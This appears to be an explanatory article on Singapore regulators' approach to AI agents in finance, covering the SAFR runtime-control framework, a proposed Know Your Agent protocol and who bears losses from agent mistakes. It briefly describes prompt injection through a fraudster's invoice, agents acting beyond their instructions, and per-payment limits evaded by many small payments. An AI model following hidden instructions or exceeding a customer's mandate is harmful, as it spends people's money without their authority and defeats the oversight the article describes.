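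Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists third-party AI among four key expectations, alongside clear accountability, control over the whole life cycle, and application in proportion to risk. The press reports don't mention what happened to the complexity measure or the separate committee.

The guidelines are least settled on AI agents. ASIFMA complained that the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning, and asked for guidance on chains of agents, in which one agent's mistake can grow as others act on it. The final guidelines cover agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what more would be useful. Firms will therefore be setting up their oversight of agents while MAS is still deciding what else to ask of them.

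## AI agents that act for customers

Chia discussed customer agents in one sentence of his 2025 keynote, saying there were projects to build agents that collect information for consumers and carry out transactions. He added that "agentic autonomy must come with sufficient guardrails", but did not specify them.

MAS spent much of the next year working on them with the industry. The MindForge toolkit of March 2026 covered agents, and a framework for checking agents' actions followed in July. Low (2026) reports in *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* that safe transactions by agents also became one of the national missions for finance, which the government first announced in the 2026 Budget.

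Agents were a main theme of Chia's keynote on 19 November 2026. Chia said their use was at an early stage but could grow quickly, and that it was time to think about the effects on financial institutions, markets and the wider economy (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*). Chia's words on agents come from two newspaper reports, Tan's and Goh's, and Goh's is the fullest account of the speech.

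### The trouble with sharing a password

Some customers already give agents the login details for their financial accounts. Chia said he "would not advise giving personal agents such access", because there was "insufficient assurance of safety". This was advice rather than a rule, and it applied to sharing login details, not to all use of agents.

An agent that has a customer's password can usually do nearly everything the customer can do online. Someone who only wants help with the electricity bill may also have given the agent the power to empty a savings account. The agent might misread an instruction or follow one that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection that Chia mentioned in 2024. The company that runs the agent may also store the password, so a thief who breaks into its systems could get it. One-time codes help only if the customer doesn't give the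 agent access to them too.

When an AI agent logs in for a customer, the bank sees what looks like an ordinary login. Chia said that a financial institution doesn't know whether the agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions. A login at three in the morning followed by a S$900 transfer to a new payee could come from the customer, an agent following instructions, an agent that has made a mistake, or a thief. The bank should treat these cases differently, but may have little information to tell them apart.

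Chia also asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Neither newspaper reports an answer.

Customers who want to use an agent may have no safer way to do it. Chia said that some payment companies and financial institutions are building interfaces for agents, but that many have not yet set terms or opened a channel for them. Similarly, many budgeting apps once asked for customers' bank passwords because banks offered no separate access. Chia's advice is sensible, but some people will probably ignore it until their bank offers an alternative.

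### More discretion, stronger controls

Chia's general principle was that an agent needs stronger assurance and controls the more it decides for itself and the greater the impact of its actions.

An agent that only reads out an account balance has little discretion and little impact. One that pays S$2,000 in rent to the same landlord every month has more impact but still hardly any discretion, and the bank can check the payment with a simple rule. An agent told to "find me cheaper car insurance and switch" has a lot of discretion, because it chooses the insurer, reads the terms and cancels the old policy. The premium may be less than the rent, but a mistake could leave the customer uninsured. It would be reasonable to let the rent payment go through automatically but ask the customer to confirm the switch.

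This is more useful than the complexity measure in MAS's draft guidelines for firms, which treated every agent as complex. But it is incomplete if a bank looks at each action separately. An agent limited to S$50 per payment could make a hundred payments in an hour, each with little impact, so the bank would also need to limit the total.

### The SAFR framework

Chia drew on lessons from the first phase of Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), an industry framework for controlling agents while they are running. Traditional AI controls mostly apply before launch or in later reviews, which is too slow for an agent that can make many payments before anyone checks them. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes SAFR as a shift towards controls at the point where the system acts.

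Under SAFR, software checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. It confirms that the agent is on a register and compares the action with the firm's rules and the user's mandate. It then approves the action, approves it but flags it for monitoring, sends it to a person, or blocks it. A log records the decision in a form that makes later tampering visible. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out the components.

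MAS published the framework on 3 July 2026 with the financial institutions and fintech firms that helped develop it through BuildFin.ai. The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore. Payment companies know a great deal about how payments go wrong. Several of these companies could also earn money from payments that agents make, so they have an interest in controls that don't interrupt those payments too often. MAS invited other firms to help with later versions (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

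Baker McKenzie (2026) told clients that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. A bank can therefore choose a different design, and MAS has not promised that adopting SAFR is enough. The AI Risk Management Guidelines apply whether or not a bank adopts SAFR. The law firms' notes explain the framework but don't assess how well it would work.

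The checkpoint relies on a register of agents. Registering an agent is straightforward when the bank runs it, but a customer may use one that the bank has never seen, from a company with which the bank has no contract.

### One payment through the Know Your Agent protocol

Chia's answer to this was a common "Know Your Agent" protocol, part of the new phase of SAFR. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks a bank makes on its customers. An agent and a bank would use the protocol to exchange information that both could trust.

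Suppose a customer, Mei, asks an agent to pay her household bills from her current account. She sets a limit of S$300 per bill and names three companies it may pay. An electricity bill for S$240 arrives, and the agent sends the bank a payment request. Chia described the protocol only in outline, so the details in this table are illustrative.

| What the bank would learn | In Mei's case | What could still be wrong |
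|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | A bill-paying assistant, with an identifier for Mei's copy | A thief may have taken control of the genuine agent |
| Whom it represents | Mei, who holds the account | A fraudster may have tricked Mei into appointing it |
| Its authority | It may make payments from the current account but not touch her savings | Mei may have withdrawn her permission since |
| Its mandate | Up to S$300 per bill, to three named companies | The recorded mandate may differ from what Mei meant |
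| Its origins and reliability | Which company built it and how well it has performed | The record may be out of date or too flattering |

With this information, the bank can decide what the agent may do and on what terms, and give it a dedicated secure channel, so Mei doesn't have to share her password. The bill is under her S$300 limit and the company is on her list, so the bank pays. If the agent asked for S$340, the bank could refuse or check with Mei. If she had shared her password instead, the bank could not have known about her limit.

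A fake bill is harder to stop. Suppose a fraudster emails a S$240 bill in the electricity company's name but with a different account number. If Mei's mandate includes the company's real account number, the bank can block the payment. If it includes only the name, the payment may look proper, and Mei loses S$240 even though the agent stayed within her limit.

A limit on each payment can also fail to control total spending. Three bills of S$290 on the same day would each pass unless Mei had set a monthly maximum. If the agent used accounts at two banks, each bank might see only the payments from its own account.

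Reliability may be the hardest item to establish. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate their agents' records, and new developers have no record. An update can also change the AI model behind an agent, so last month's results may be a poor guide to how it behaves today. An independent tester could help, but would need to retest agents as they change. It is unclear from the newspaper reports who would vouch for the information.

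Other companies are working on the same problem. Blockhead (2026) reported in April that the Singapore company MetaComp had its own "KYA" framework to govern the next stage of its business. MetaComp was also planning tools that agents could use for cross-border payments, treasury and wealth management. If every supplier had its own version, a bank would have to support several or turn some customers' agents away. A common protocol would avoid this if agent developers adopted it, but many of them are outside Singapore and MAS doesn't supervise them.

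### Who pays for a mistake?

The protocol would give Mei's bank better evidence, but it wouldn't decide who bears her loss from the fake bill.

Chiang reported that Gan had said the day before that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf. This suggests that a company is accountable if its treasury agent sends money to the wrong account. Mei is a private customer, so the statement doesn't clearly cover her. MAS's guidelines hold firms accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver, but an agent that Mei chose herself isn't obviously part of the bank's service.

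A bank can also be accountable without having to pay. For example, MAS could ask the bank to explain why it accepted the agent's instruction, but not require it to refund Mei.

Making Mei bear the loss would give customers a reason to choose agents carefully and set low limits. But she can't inspect the software, and she may not know that a company name is a weaker safeguard than an account number. The bank is better able to absorb the loss and check payees, but if it had to refund every mistake, it might accept only a few agents, probably from large companies. The developer is best able to fix an agent that pays fake bills, but its terms of service may exclude such losses, and Mei may find it hard to pursue a company abroad.

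The protocol would make some disputes easier to settle. If the bank received a limit of S$300 but paid S$340, the bank is clearly at fault. If the agent gave the bank a higher limit than Mei had set, the developer bears more of the responsibility. The fake bill is a harder case because the bank followed the mandate and Mei did nothing unusual. Chia said that "Actions and outcomes have to come with accountability", which leaves open who should refund her.

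### Two trials with digital money

MAS and the Future of Finance Institute announced a sandbox for agents and digital money on 18 November. It is called the Agentic Money Sandbox, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). Chia described its first two uses the next day.

In corporate treasury management, the company limits what its agent may do, and the bank limits which of the agent's instructions it will accept. For example, a company might tell its agent to keep at least S$500,000 in its operating account and to move money only between its own accounts. If the agent misjudged next week's payments, the company might lose some interest or pay a bill late, but the money would stay in its accounts. The bank could enforce the restriction by rejecting any transfer to an outside account.

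The other use is payments, where customers' agents would give instructions to pay with tokenised deposits or stablecoins. The bank or payment company would verify each agent's identity and authority, and apply its own risk controls before carrying out the transaction. Goh's report doesn't specify who sets the agents' spending limit. Presumably the customer does, since Chia said consumers and businesses need "meaningful control" over their agents' objectives, mandate and actions.

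The treasury trial looks easier. A company and its bank can negotiate who pays if the agent goes wrong, and the company probably has staff who watch its accounts. A consumer usually has to accept the bank's standard terms and may not notice a wrong payment for weeks.

Digital money might reduce some of the risk. Gan mentioned building conditions into transactions. A tokenised payment from Mei could carry the condition that only the electricity company's real account may receive it, which would block payment of the fake bill. But someone has to think of the condition beforehand and get the account number right, and money that does reach a fraudster may be hard to recover.

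Chia expected the two uses to provide lessons about benefits and safeguards. The institute will also help firms pilot SAFR, according to the MAS announcement in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026). The pilots could show how often the checks catch a bad payment. MAS, lawmakers or the banks, through their own contracts, would still have to decide who pays when the checks fail.

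### How the press covered the 2026 keynote

The Straits Times and The Business Times published their reports within a minute of each other but led with different points. Goh's headline in The Straits Times was a warning not to give AI agents login details. Tan opened with the protocol in The Business Times and reached the warning a few paragraphs later. About three hours later, AsiaOne ran a story with the same headline and opening as Goh's. That evening, CNA's video report, *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026), also had the warning in its title, although its summary was about the protocol.

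Readers can act on the warning at once, so it makes a good lead for a general newspaper, but it makes the speech sound more hostile to agents than it was. Goh's headline changed Chia's "I would not advise" to "Don't", while much of what Chia announced was meant to help agents gain access to financial services safely. MAS's own summary of the speech includes the phrase "enabling safe AI agents" and doesn't mention passwords. Tan's lead gives a better idea of the policy and probably suited The Business Times's readers, some of whom will have to decide whether their firms accept agents.

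The reports also differ on who will create the protocol. Goh wrote that MAS "will develop" it, and CNA that Singapore "is developing" it. Tan wrote that MAS "will facilitate" its development, though the web page's title reads "MAS to develop". None of them quotes Chia on this. If MAS writes the protocol itself, it can decide what information an agent must provide. If it only facilitates the work, banks, payment companies and agent developers will have more say, including over how much they must reveal about an agent's reliability. Tan's wording fits better with how MAS produced SAFR, but MAS may well lead the work and still leave much of the drafting to industry.
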